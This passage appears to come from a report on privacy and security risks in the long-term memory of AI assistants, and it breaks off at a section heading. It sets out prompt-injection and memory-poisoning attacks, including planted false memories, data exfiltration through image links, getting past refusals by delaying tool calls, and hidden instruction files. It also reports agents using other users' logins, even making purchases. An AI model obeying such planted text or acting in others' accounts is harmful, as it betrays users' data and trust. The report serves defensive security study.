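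allowed(m, r, t) = 1

The assistant should share the entry about the clinic when the user asks it to fill in the clinic's booking form, but not when she asks for a weather forecast. Gao and colleagues propose a similar rule that restricts each tool to certain categories of record, but they did not test it.

Separation also doesn't protect data from parties that legitimately see part of the result. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, trace one medical restriction through an assistant that schedules appointments. The company hosting the memory can see that the assistant looked something up, the booking service sees the time it chose, and a later session may recover the restriction from a summary. Encrypting the stored entry would not hide the appointment time from the booking service, which needs it to make the booking.

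A tool that many people use creates a further risk if it requires them to log in. The access token that the agent presents can identify each user, which lets the attacker link each stolen record to a name.

### Confusion between users who share a store

Where users do share a memory, one person's assistant may use another person's information by mistake. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this with login details in AppWorld, a simulation with 99 users and working copies of everyday apps. There is no attacker, and the agent simply retrieves a password it saved while serving someone else. They split the probability of harm into three factors:

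P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(misuse | exposure) × P(account change | misuse)

In a store of 763 logins, another user's login was among the top five results for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. The models rarely misused these logins under ordinary retrieval. DeepSeek Flash acted in someone else's account in at most 3 of 60 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

To test the worst case, the researchers then replaced the user's own login in memory with another person's and presented it as the user's record. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something in it in 4 to 15. The other person's login was much less dangerous when memory also contained the right one, with misuse falling from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5.

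These counts understate the loss of confidentiality. Most misuse of email accounts was reading the other person's messages, which did not count as harm because it changed nothing. Task success did not rule out misuse, since 29 runs passed AppWorld's official check while using someone else's account. In one of them, the agent bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

### Inference from personalised behaviour

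The colleague who notices hotels near the hospital on the traveller's screen is an example of what Salha-Galvan and Xu call behavioural leakage. How much the colleague learns depends on how often the assistant would recommend such a hotel to someone who is not a patient. By Bayes' rule, each observation y changes the odds that the traveller is a patient:

odds after = odds before × P(y | patient) / P(y | not a patient)

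In an example with invented figures, 1% of visitors to Zurich are patients, and the assistant makes this recommendation to 60% of patients and 5% of other visitors. One observation multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the probability from 1% to about 11%. Two independent observations raise it to 59%, and three raise it to 95%. Seeing the same hotel three times would be much weaker evidence, because all three recommendations may come from one stored preference. The colleague would need different clues, such as the hotel, the travel dates and a sudden change in restaurants.

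The evidence for this route is thinner than for SPORE or MEXTRA. Salha-Galvan and Xu cite research on recommender systems in which outsiders used recommendations to infer private attributes or reconstruct users' behaviour, but report no experiment of their own. The MemJoin researchers describe work by Fairoze and colleagues (2026) on recovering secrets from statistical patterns in a model's harmless-looking answers. Neither line of work concerns the stored profiles of commercial assistants. However, the experiments on film recommendations and flights to Hawaii show that a chatbot's answers can depend on its model of the user, which this kind of inference requires.

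### Leaks without an attacker

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models share stored facts with the wrong people. They used *contextual integrity*, a theory that judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting in which it occurs. For example, a salary may belong in a loan application but not in a message to a landlord about a broken heater. They created ten synthetic people with an average of 147 personal facts each. For each person, they gave the model all the facts and about 45 tasks that involved writing to recipients such as employers, doctors and landlords.

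The violation rate covers only facts that at least one task required the model to withhold. It is the share of those facts that the model revealed at least once where it should not have, over all tasks and five attempts at each. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that the model included.

| Model | Violations (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
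| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates are cumulative, so a model with a low leak rate in a single conversation can still expose a substantial amount of data over a year of use. If each answer independently has probability p of revealing a fact, the probability that n answers reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, that probability is 33% after 40 answers. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts at each task, the total rose to 25.1%.

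Models were better at choosing the right subject than at choosing which details of it to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. *CI-Work*, a benchmark that simulates office work, reported violation rates of 15.8 to 50.9%, and agents that were better at their tasks often leaked more. Training for helpfulness can also make leaks worse. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model fine-tuned this way may volunteer details of an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

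*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a different kind of leakage, in which the answer goes to the user herself. It counted a failure when a memory from one area of life inappropriately influenced an answer about another, such as when memories of someone's education affected advice about health. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and rates ranged from 4.0% for GPT-5.2 to 91.0% for a version of Qwen3. Such a failure reveals nothing to anyone else unless the user forwards the answer or someone sees her screen.

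The same benchmark separately tests *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. The researchers stored beliefs or personal attributes of the user and asked questions that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was 97.8%. This test measures the quality of answers, so the result shouldn't count as evidence that confidential data leaks. It is more relevant to memory poisoning, since a model that defers to a user's stored beliefs may also defer to beliefs an attacker has planted.

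Both rates describe deliberately difficult cases. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The rates do not mean that half of all ordinary answers contain a misplaced memory.

### What synthetic profiles can show

All of these experiments used invented users or records from existing datasets. This avoids harming real people and gives researchers a complete list of what the memory contains, which they need to calculate the share that leaked. They can also change a single detail, such as whether a note names its owner, and attribute any difference to that change. Results from synthetic profiles are good evidence that a kind of leak exists and that one design leaks more than another under the same conditions.

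Laboratory experiments are poor evidence of how often real users' stored data leaks. A CIMemories profile contains up to 189 facts about three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's infidelity, while an actual memory may consist mostly of recipes and work. GPT-5, rather than real people, decided which facts counted as private. It labelled them while imitating three attitudes to privacy, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. This removes many of the disputed cases, which may be the ones in which a real user would most want to be asked.

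The data has practical faults too. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) does not use CIMemories for its main experiments, partly because many of the dataset's memories make sense only alongside others and partly because a large share of the labels in the released version are missing.

### Countermeasures and their cost

A system that remembers nothing leaks nothing, so a reduction in leakage means little without a measure of what the user loses.

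| Countermeasure | Effect on leakage | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Load only memories above a 60% similarity threshold (*PersistBench*) | Leakage failures fell from 50% to 0% | Failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20% to 97% |
| Let a second model select the memories (*PersistBench*) | Leakage failures fell from 50% to 31% | Failures to use a relevant memory rose from 19% to 27% |
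| Name the owner in each login note (So and colleagues) | Misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 runs | Three to five fewer successful tasks per model, out of 35 |
| Filter tool replies for hostile instructions (Gao and colleagues) | Extraction by SPORE fell from 80.0% to 54.0% | No figure given |
| Forbid the agent to transmit private data (Gao and colleagues) | Extraction by SPORE fell from 80.0% to 32.5% | No figure given |

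The strict similarity threshold makes memory nearly useless. It would keep the traveller's treatment out of a request for a cake recipe, but it would probably also drop the note that she is a vegetarian. Selection by a second model is a more plausible compromise, though it doesn't prevent most of the leakage.

Naming the owner has the best trade-off in the table, but it addresses only accidental misuse. When So and colleagues wrongly labelled another person's login as the user's own, misuse returned in 13 to 32 of 35 runs, depending on the model and the wording. The name therefore has to come from an authenticated session. The team found that only dividing the store by user eliminated exposure, and they recommend using owner names as well. Part of the drawback of naming the owner may come from the narrative style of the notes. When they put the owner's name at the start of a plain record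 instead, the two models they tested relied on stored passwords about as much as before, and misuse was still low, at 3 and 4 of 35 runs.

Instructions to the model are less dependable. In CIMemories, telling models to be careful about privacy made them share everything or nothing. In the login experiment, telling Claude Sonnet 5 to use only the requester's own credentials reduced misuse from 31 runs to 25. A ban on transmitting private data worked better against SPORE, but an attacker who can test attacks against the ban may find wording that gets past it.

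Training may work better than instructions. Training a small Qwen3 model with the method in *It Takes Two* (2026) kept its violation rate on CIMemories below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. That test involved no attacker, so it doesn't show whether the trained model would resist a hostile tool.

Salha-Galvan and Xu recommend asking whether the system needs the information, a principle that data protection law also contains. A travel assistant needs a traveller's destination and seat preference, but it can book the flight without knowing why she is going. If it never stores the reason, no tool can extract it directly, although someone may still infer it from the dates and the hotel.

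## Researchers' demonstrations against released products

In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a released product, normally from their own account, and publishes the steps, often with a video. A successful demonstration proves that the attack worked on that version of the product. It does not show how often the attack works, because researchers publish the attempt that succeeded and rarely count the failures. Most laboratory experiments, by contrast, attack imitations of commercial assistants, which lets researchers repeat an attack hundreds of times and calculate a success rate. A demonstration also does not prove that anyone has used the attack against a real victim, or that the attack still works.

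### Profile pollution before AI assistants

Attacks on user models are older than AI assistants. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) showed that an unrelated web page could falsify the histories that YouTube, Google Search and Amazon used to personalise their results. They used *cross-site request forgery*, in which a page makes the visitor's browser send requests to another website, which treats them as the visitor's own. If someone signed in to Google had opened such a page, Google would have recorded searches that person never made.

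On YouTube, the researchers planted videos that people often watched alongside the ones they wanted to promote. Using accounts with no history, they did this for 100 popular channels and then opened 114 test videos for each. YouTube suggested a promoted video beside every test video. Real accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers, 14 saw a promoted video beside all three videos they chose to watch. A longer history generally gave more protection, although YouTube still showed promoted videos nearly 80% of the time to one account with almost 3,500 earlier viewings. MemoryDojo later found a similar protective tendency in AI agents, whose earlier conversations compete with the hostile entry.

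Google personalised results using both a user's recent activity and a long-term profile, and the attack could exploit either. Planting one to three searches exploited recent activity. It raised the position of 44% of the 846 target pages that were already among the first ten results, but the effect ended after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. Planting 25 searches could change the long-term profile. This raised 17% of 4,959 such pages and kept them higher through 20 unrelated searches. The 17% counts a page as a success if any of 25 attempts worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. In a test of 100 successful cases, 72% of the pages still ranked higher after 60 unrelated searches.

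Amazon kept the history relevant to its recommendations in the visitor's browser and used only the latest entries. The attack got about 78% of the best-selling products the researchers tried recommended to new accounts, but only 5% of the gift cards.

*Your Online Interests Pwned*, a sequel to *Take This Personally*, examined advertising profiles. In it, an attacker biased the choice of advertisements towards companies that paid more. The attacker could influence up to 74% of advertisements shown through re-marketing, which is based on a person's earlier visits to a site, and up to 12% of those based on general interests. On average, the attack could raise a fraudulent publisher's revenue by as much as 33%.

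Websites can stop cross-site request forgery by accepting only requests that carry a token they issued. Xing and colleagues pointed out that this would also stop services from learning from their users' activity on other sites, which services used to improve personalisation. The same conflict applies to AI assistants, which are useful partly because they learn from emails and documents that other people wrote. Assistants are also easier to influence, because Corvane Travel can state the preference it wants in a sentence, whereas the 2013 attacker had to work out which clicks would produce the desired recommendation.

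### False memories in ChatGPT

The security researcher Johann Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it in 2024. In *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he tried three entry points: a Google Doc mentioned in a chat, an uploaded image, and a web page that ChatGPT opens. The Google Doc contained a list of things to remember. ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. The image also worked. Rehberger found that he could plant dozens of false memories at once and that hostile text could also delete all of the user's saved memories.

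Planting memories through a web page was less reliable. ChatGPT read the hostile text but at first refused to save anything to memory. Rehberger got past the refusal a few times, either by also asking for a picture or by delaying the request until the user sent a later message. He suspected that OpenAI was using a language model to recognise hostile instructions. A fixed rule that disabled the memory tool after ChatGPT had read a web page would have stopped both methods.

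OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because a stranger could change the user's stored data and, through it, every later conversation. Such tampering is an ordinary breach of data integrity, whatever part the language model played in it. The classification also matters because a company may handle the two kinds of report through different teams and on different schedules.

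Rehberger's next demonstration attacked availability. In *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a web page or document made ChatGPT store a false memory that the user preferred a maintenance notice as the answer to every question. ChatGPT then gave that notice in reply to every question in every new chat. The other memories were intact, but the assistant was useless until the user found and deleted the entry or switched memory off. Rehberger presented this as further evidence that OpenAI had classified the problem wrongly, and he recorded no fix.

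An attack on confidentiality did lead to a fix. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* combined a false memory with an older way of stealing data through images. When an app displays an image from the web, it requests the image from a server, and the image's address can contain other text. A hostile page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction to display an image (which could be invisible) from Rehberger's server and to put the conversation in the address. ChatGPT loaded the memory into each new chat, so it kept sending him the user's messages and its own replies.

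OpenAI had known about the image route since April 2023. That December it added a check on image addresses, but only in the web version. The check ran on the user's device, so each new app needed its own, and the Mac and Android apps were released without one. Rehberger reported the full attack in June 2024, and OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September with version 1.2024.247.

The fix closed the image route for sending data out, but a web page could still make ChatGPT store whatever the page's author wanted, as Rehberger stressed when he published the attack. Losing the image route is a serious obstacle for a spy who needs to receive the user's messages. It would not affect Corvane Travel, because its sentence has its effect inside the traveller's conversation, without any data being sent out.

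### Gemini and the calendar invitations

Google had already restricted Gemini's memory when Rehberger tested it in late 2024, and Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools while processing untrusted text. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes how he got round this by delaying the memory write, a method Dash and colleagues later classed as conditional command insertion. He uploaded a document and asked Gemini to summarize it. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end the summary with a question and save certain facts once he replied. Gemini stored, among other things, that Rehberger was 102 years old, and used this when he asked about his age.

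Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact, but left open the possibility of a fix. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. He acknowledged that Gemini showed a notice with a link to the saved information whenever it used the memory tool, so an attentive user could catch the change. His post mentions no fix. According to Techzine, Google had dealt with earlier Gemini attacks by restricting the links that could carry data out, and then took no further steps against the delayed instructions themselves.

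Google responded more fully when an attack exposed saved information. *Gemini Browsing Tool* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how hostile instructions could make Gemini open a web address containing the user's saved information and location. The attack avoided Google's restrictions on images and links because the browsing tool made the request. Tenable reported the flaw on 16 April 2025. Google first classified it as an abuse risk, later raised its priority and paid a reward, and announced a fix on 18 June. Tenable confirmed the next day that the attack no longer worked.

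An attack through a calendar invitation needs even less cooperation from the user than one through a document. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put hostile instructions in the titles of calendar events and sent the invitations to their own accounts. When the user asked a Gemini assistant about the week's events, the assistant read the titles. Some of the instructions took effect only after the user replied with a word such as "thanks". The researchers used these instructions to delete appointments, switch on a boiler, open windows and start a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

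None of these attacks changed Gemini's long-term memory. The paper's abstract lists permanent memory poisoning among the classes of attack it demonstrates, but for that class Nassi and colleagues cite Rehberger's post and add no test. The two publications therefore contain only one demonstration of the Gemini memory attack. The invitations show that a stranger could get instructions into Gemini without persuading the user to upload anything, but no one has tested whether those instructions could have written a memory at the time.

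Google learned of the attacks in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to work on them. By June it had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect hostile instructions. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in a statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product.

### A travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock

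*When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, describes an attack by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, on a chatbot the group made with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents. The chatbot could book trips and read websites. The researchers kept Amazon's default prompts, gave each user a separate memory and left Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, switched off.

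The attack targeted the summary that is saved to memory at the end of each session. The model that writes this summary receives any web page the chatbot has read. The researchers' page contained forged markers that made part of its text appear to be outside the conversation, among the instructions for writing the summary. It also contained an invented exchange between user and assistant that repeated the hostile instructions. The model copied these instructions into the summary under a made-up heading.

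Several days later, the user returned to book another trip. The chatbot made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server, using the same tool it used to read websites. The attack only required the user to give the chatbot a link, and the user never saw anything unusual. The chatbot's first answer looked normal because the attack targeted the summary and did not affect the live conversation, and there was no equivalent of ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice.

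Unit 42 says this was not a vulnerability in Bedrock, and Amazon replied that developers could easily reduce the risk by turning on Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agreed that this and another built-in check could stop the attack, but it published no results with either one active. The demonstration is therefore good evidence about agents configured as Unit 42's was, but weak evidence about well-configured ones. It is not known how many real agents have a similar configuration to Unit 42's. Palo Alto Networks sells products that filter prompts and web addresses, and the article recommends several of them.

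### MemoryTrap in Claude Code

In its MemoryTrap demonstration, Cisco reached Claude Code's memory without persuading the model to write anything. A programmer asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. Claude Code finds that some packages are missing and offers to install them. The programmer agrees and accepts a dialog about trusting the project. One of the packages contains a script that runs during installation, which is a normal feature of the package manager npm and a well-known means of attack.

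The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting to add hostile text to each prompt, and altered the command that starts Claude Code so that automatic memory came back on if the user had disabled it. The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, where the model gave them high authority. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin each reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code followed the instruction every time. They then planted bad security advice. When they asked where to keep a secret access key, Claude Code recommended putting it directly in the shared source code and gave no warning.

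Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. It also disputed part of the premise, arguing that Claude Code fully trusts the user of the computer and by design lets scripts running as that user change settings and memories. The attack required an untrusted project, and Anthropic holds users responsible for checking the packages they install.

Much of this objection is sound. A script that can rewrite memory files can usually also read the user's documents or install other malicious software, so the serious breach happens before memory is involved. But unlike ordinary malware, altered memory can make a trusted assistant give bad advice, even in projects that have nothing to do with the malicious package, and a programmer may pass that advice on to colleagues.

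Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) describes MemoryTrap as remediated. OWASP's co-lead for the risk category, who worked on the finding, more cautiously calls the change the right fix for the particular path the team found. Given Anthropic's position on trusted scripts, a malicious package can presumably still edit the files, but the model should give their contents less weight.

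### Which flaws the developers fixed

The table covers the attacks on AI systems described above. The last column gives the status the researchers reported, which may have changed since.

| Case | Route | Property violated | What the user has to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, false memories (2024) | Google Doc, image or web page | Integrity; also availability if the text deletes memories | Have ChatGPT read the material | OpenAI closed the report; browsing had partial protection |
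| ChatGPT, maintenance notice (2024) | Web page or document | Integrity and availability | The same | No fix recorded; deleting the entry restores service |
| ChatGPT for Mac, SpAIware (2024) | Web page or document | Integrity and confidentiality | The same, then keep using ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked the image route; pages could still write memories |
| Gemini, false memories (2025) | Uploaded document | Integrity | Ask for a summary, then reply | No fix recorded |
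| Gemini, saved information (2025) | Hostile instructions that use the browsing tool | Confidentiality | Have Gemini process the instructions | Google fixed it; Tenable confirmed this |
| Gemini, calendar invitations (2025) | Event title | All three, but without changing long-term memory | Ask about events; for some attacks, also reply | Google added several defences |
| Bedrock travel chatbot (2025) | Web page | Integrity and confidentiality | Give the chatbot a link | Developers can switch on protections |
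| Claude Code, MemoryTrap (2026) | Software package | Integrity | Approve an installation | Anthropic reduced the authority of memories |

The clearest repairs closed a channel through which data left the product. A developer can block a specific channel, and a tester can repeat the attack to see whether data still gets out, as Tenable did. Stopping false memories is harder because the memory tool must still accept true ones. None of the accounts in the table reports that a developer had completely stopped untrusted text from creating memories, and Pulipaka and colleagues' checks in the live interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude suggest that this was still possible in 2026.

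Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July, with methods ranging from an attack on Claude's extension for the Chrome browser to poisoned memory. The same month, Antipov's *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* (2026) described MEMGHOST, which plants false memories in OpenClaw by email. Even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved the false data in 49% of cases. Few demonstrations report a write rate, the share of cases in which false data is saved. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered a threat model from the security company Forcepoint. It is an analysis of how an agent could trust hidden web text weeks later in an unrelated task, so it should not count as another demonstration.

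### How much the user has to do

Developers often treat an attack as less serious if the user has to take part in it. Every attack in the table requires the user to do something, from asking about the week's appointments to approving an installation. The 2013 attacks required the user only to visit a web page, in most cases while signed in to the service.

Security engineers call an attack "one-click" if the victim has to do something and "zero-click" if not. Nassi and colleagues argue that how often people take an action matters more than whether an attack requires it. They call their method a "1/2-click" attack because people check their calendars several times a day, so an attacker can send an invitation and wait for the victim to look. Some calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders, but the researchers expect most people to leave the default in place, and they note that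 an invitation from a spouse or colleague would get through anyway.

They also scored the likelihood of each attack from 0 to 3, as the average of six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and user interaction. Their description of the calendar attacks corresponds to

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which their scale calls "very likely". They give the Gemini memory attack the same rating and call its impact minor, which makes the overall risk medium. Uploading a document is less routine than checking a calendar, so the last score should arguably be 1. The average would then be about 2.3, or "likely", and the overall risk would still be medium.

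Google agreed that the impact was small but rated the likelihood low. The disagreement may be partly about what "likelihood" means. The researchers' score measures how easily someone could carry out the attack, and an easy attack can still be rare if few people have a reason to try it. Researchers can show how easy an attack is by demonstrating it, but they would need records of real attacks to determine how often it happens.

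Rehberger's victim says "yes" to hearing more about a document's subject, and Cisco's programmer agrees to install a package, but neither has agreed to a change in memory, so it is hard to hold them responsible for one. Rehberger recommended that Gemini ask for explicit confirmation before saving anything new. If the traveller's assistant did this, she would see the sentence about Corvane Travel and could reject it. This would not have helped Cisco's programmer, because the script wrote to the files directly.

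## Attacks and attempts recorded outside the laboratory

The best-documented attempts to plant memories in real users' assistants come from companies promoting themselves. In a study published in February 2026, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember a firm favourably.

### How a summary button carries a second request

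Most major assistants accept links that contain a prompt in the web address. When someone clicks the link, the assistant opens with the prompt in its input field. A website can use this honestly, for example with a button that asks ChatGPT to summarise the page. The companies in Microsoft's study added a second request, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations.

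Suppose Corvane Travel publishes a guide to Zurich with a "Summarize with AI" button. A traveller clicks it and gets a useful summary. Her assistant may also save a note that Corvane Travel is an authority on flights, because the button's link contained a prompt to do both.

The prompt in the link reaches the assistant as the traveller's own message, whereas hostile text in a document or email arrives as outside material. An assistant that ignored every instruction in web pages and emails could therefore still follow the prompt, and a record of the memory's source might list her as the author. Microsoft describes these prompts as running automatically after the click. Software can distinguish a prompt in a link from one the user typed, so developers could make it block linked prompts from saving memories, or wait to run them until the user has read the text and pressed Enter.

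### The companies and their tools

Every case involved a real business. The firms worked in finance, health, law, software, marketing and recipes, among other fields, and one sold security products. One prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Most of the examples Microsoft printed contain only a request for trust, but the most aggressive prompts put whole advertisements into memory, including lists of product features. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers have left there, though it reports no test of this.

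Many of these firms probably did not invent the method. *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) described it in June 2025 under the name CiteMET. Yesilyurt, a marketer whose traffic from Google was falling, compared the idea to building an email list. His post offered sample links for five AI services, a free link generator and a plugin for WordPress websites. He suggested that online shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that shoppers' AI assistants would already remember the brand when asked what to buy. LLMrefs' *citemet*, a code package, lets programmers add similar buttons to any site.

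Microsoft traced the trend to such tools and believes they explain how fast it spread. The timing fits, since Microsoft published its count less than eight months after Yesilyurt wrote that nobody was using the buttons yet. But Microsoft does not say how many of the 31 companies used his method.

### What the count of 50 measures

The number of memories that a link changes depends on three things:

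memories changed = people who see the link × share who click × write rate

Microsoft doesn't report how many people each link reached, how many clicked it, or how often a click changed the assistant's memory. In a hypothetical case where a link reaches 10,000 people, 1% click it and half of those clicks change a memory, the link would change 50 memories. Microsoft would count it as one prompt, the same as a link nobody clicked. To estimate the effect on purchases, researchers would also need to know how often the assistant retrieves and uses the changed memories, and what share of users follow its advice.

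The count is also a poor measure of how common the practice is. The true number of companies could be much higher than 31, because the count covers only links that passed through email, and many buttons are on web pages whose addresses nobody emails. Microsoft does not give the total number of links it reviewed, so readers cannot calculate a share.

Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness differed between assistants and changed over time. Several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot no longer occurred when its researchers tried to reproduce them. The post's example of a successful write uses a fictional website, which appears in an assistant's saved memories after the click. This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but not that it worked for any of the 31 companies.

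The marketers' evidence is weaker. Yesilyurt published screenshots of visits from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity but did not compare them with visits to a site without the buttons. He expected few readers to click, and acknowledged that the method did not work for users of ChatGPT's free version. He also claimed that the buttons create "brand footprints" in users' prompt histories, and some marketers hoped that many clicks would raise a site's standing for all users. A writer for Search Engine Journal tested this with a ChatGPT account that had no memory of the promoted site, and ChatGPT did not cite it. One trial proves little, but the result is consistent with each user's memory affecting only that user's answers.

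Some later accounts reuse Microsoft's figures without adding new ones. Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, for example, repeats the figures of 31 companies and 60 days. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) is a separate field study of a related technique, in which website owners place instructions in their pages. One of its examples tells AI crawlers to write a positive review of an Excel tutorial. Another asks any language model reading the page to email its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. Both are meant to produce an immediate response rather than a lasting preference, so they are not evidence for or against Microsoft's count.

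### Attack or aggressive marketing

Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it to adware, software that installs itself without clear consent and keeps showing advertisements. The method's creator rejects this description. He told de Wet that "remember" was never meant to be coercive (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026). LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* describes the clicks as "user-initiated shares".

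The user clicks the link herself, so the dispute is about what she agrees to by clicking. A fair test is whether she knew the link would change her assistant's memory and consented to it. Search Engine Journal applied much the same test before Microsoft published its study. Its writer did not object to a button that only summarised the page, but thought a request to remember the site counted as a "nudge" only if the publisher disclosed it.

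By this test, a button labelled "Summarize this page and remember Corvane Travel" is marketing, even if the prompt behind it is identical to one Microsoft found. A button labelled only "Summarize with AI" fails the test, because the traveller asked only for a summary. Yesilyurt's comparison with an email list weakens his argument here, since people normally know when they have joined one.

The marketers' best defense is that the prompt is visible, both in the link's address when the user points at the button and in the input field. But a user who wants a summary has little reason to decode a long web address, and if the prompt runs immediately, she sees it in the input field too late to object. The defense is stronger when the assistant waits for her to press Enter, although she may do so without reading the prompt.

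They might also reply that the stored statement is true, because a good health website may well be an authoritative source. But the assistant treats the entry as the user's judgment when it is the website's, which breaches the integrity of her record even if the website is excellent. A recipe site that does this is less dangerous than a thief, and the harm depends heavily on the subject. A biased source of medical or financial advice could harm the user far more than a biased source of recipes.

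In *CiteMET Method Part 2* (2025), Yesilyurt recommends ending articles with notes that ask AI systems to cite the author's site on certain subjects, a technique that requires no click. He does this in his own articles and argues that the notes are structured data rather than spam. A note that only describes an article is an ordinary label, but one that tells an assistant whom to cite in other discussions is a mild form of indirect prompt injection, and the reader may never learn that it is there. The technique may not work, since ChatGPT did not follow the instructions when Yesilyurt had it visit a test page full of instructions for language models.

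Microsoft has an interest in the argument too, because it sells both an assistant and security software. But the consent test does not depend on Microsoft's choice of words. Most of the prompts it describes fail that test because they were behind buttons that offered only to summarize or share content.

### TrapDoor and the instruction files of coding assistants

Criminals have targeted the files that tell AI coding assistants how to behave. In May 2026, the security company Socket described TrapDoor, a campaign that spread malware through npm, PyPI and Crates.io, three public collections of software packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions. The packages were disguised as tools for cryptocurrency and AI developers, and stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to cloud accounts.

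Several of the npm packages also planted text in CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, which Claude Code and the code editor Cursor read for a project's standing instructions. The text was a hidden instruction to the assistant to run a "security scan" that searched for secrets and sent them to the attackers. The Hacker News does not mention any change to the separate notes that Claude Code writes for itself, but the effect could be similar because an instruction file also persists between sessions.

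As with MemoryTrap, malware already running on the computer can steal secrets without the assistant's help, so the likely advantage of the instruction files is persistence. A programmer might remove the package and replace the stolen passwords but overlook one changed text file, and the assistant could then hand over the new passwords. TrapDoor also used several other methods to persist, including scheduled tasks and scripts that run whenever the programmer saves a version of the code.

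The attackers also submitted the instruction files as proposed contributions to well-known open-source AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. If a project's maintainers had accepted such a file, it could have reached the coding assistant of anyone who worked on that project, without anyone having to install a package. Socket thinks the attackers were probably testing whether this would work. The Hacker News does not report that any maintainer accepted a file.

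### Theft of an agent's memory

The security company Hudson Rock reported a theft from a real user of OpenClaw. An *infostealer*, malware that collects valuable data from a computer, copied the agent's memory files, a file describing its character and rules, an access token and a private cryptographic key. If the traveller used OpenClaw, the same malware could take the entry about the clinic.

Hudson Rock believes the malware took the memory by accident while looking for passwords and similar secrets, because it had no component made for OpenClaw. But the company also says the malware searched for particular folder names, and gives OpenClaw's folder as an example. If the malware's developers included that name in the search, they already knew the folder was worth stealing. Hudson Rock expects future infostealers to include components for reading such memory files.

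What investigators found in these cases is easy to confuse with what they concluded from it.

| Case | Confirmed | Inferred | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary links (Microsoft) | 31 companies used prompts that ask assistants to remember them | Users may not notice the change | How many people clicked and how many memories changed |
| TrapDoor packages (The Hacker News) | The code steals secrets and plants AI instructions | The attackers chose package names to attract cryptocurrency and AI developers | Whether any victim's assistant obeyed the instructions |
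| TrapDoor contributions (The Hacker News) | The attackers submitted instruction files to public projects | They were testing a new way to spread | Whether any file reached other programmers |
| OpenClaw theft (Hudson Rock) | Malware copied memory files and keys from one computer | The files probably held private messages and appointments | Whether the thief read the files or used the keys |

Only the last case includes a confirmed loss of a real user's stored memory. None of these investigations identifies a user whose assistant acted on a planted entry. SOCRadar, another security company, notes that public reports on TrapDoor don't give a definitive list of victims or a figure for losses.

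### Why nobody has a reliable count

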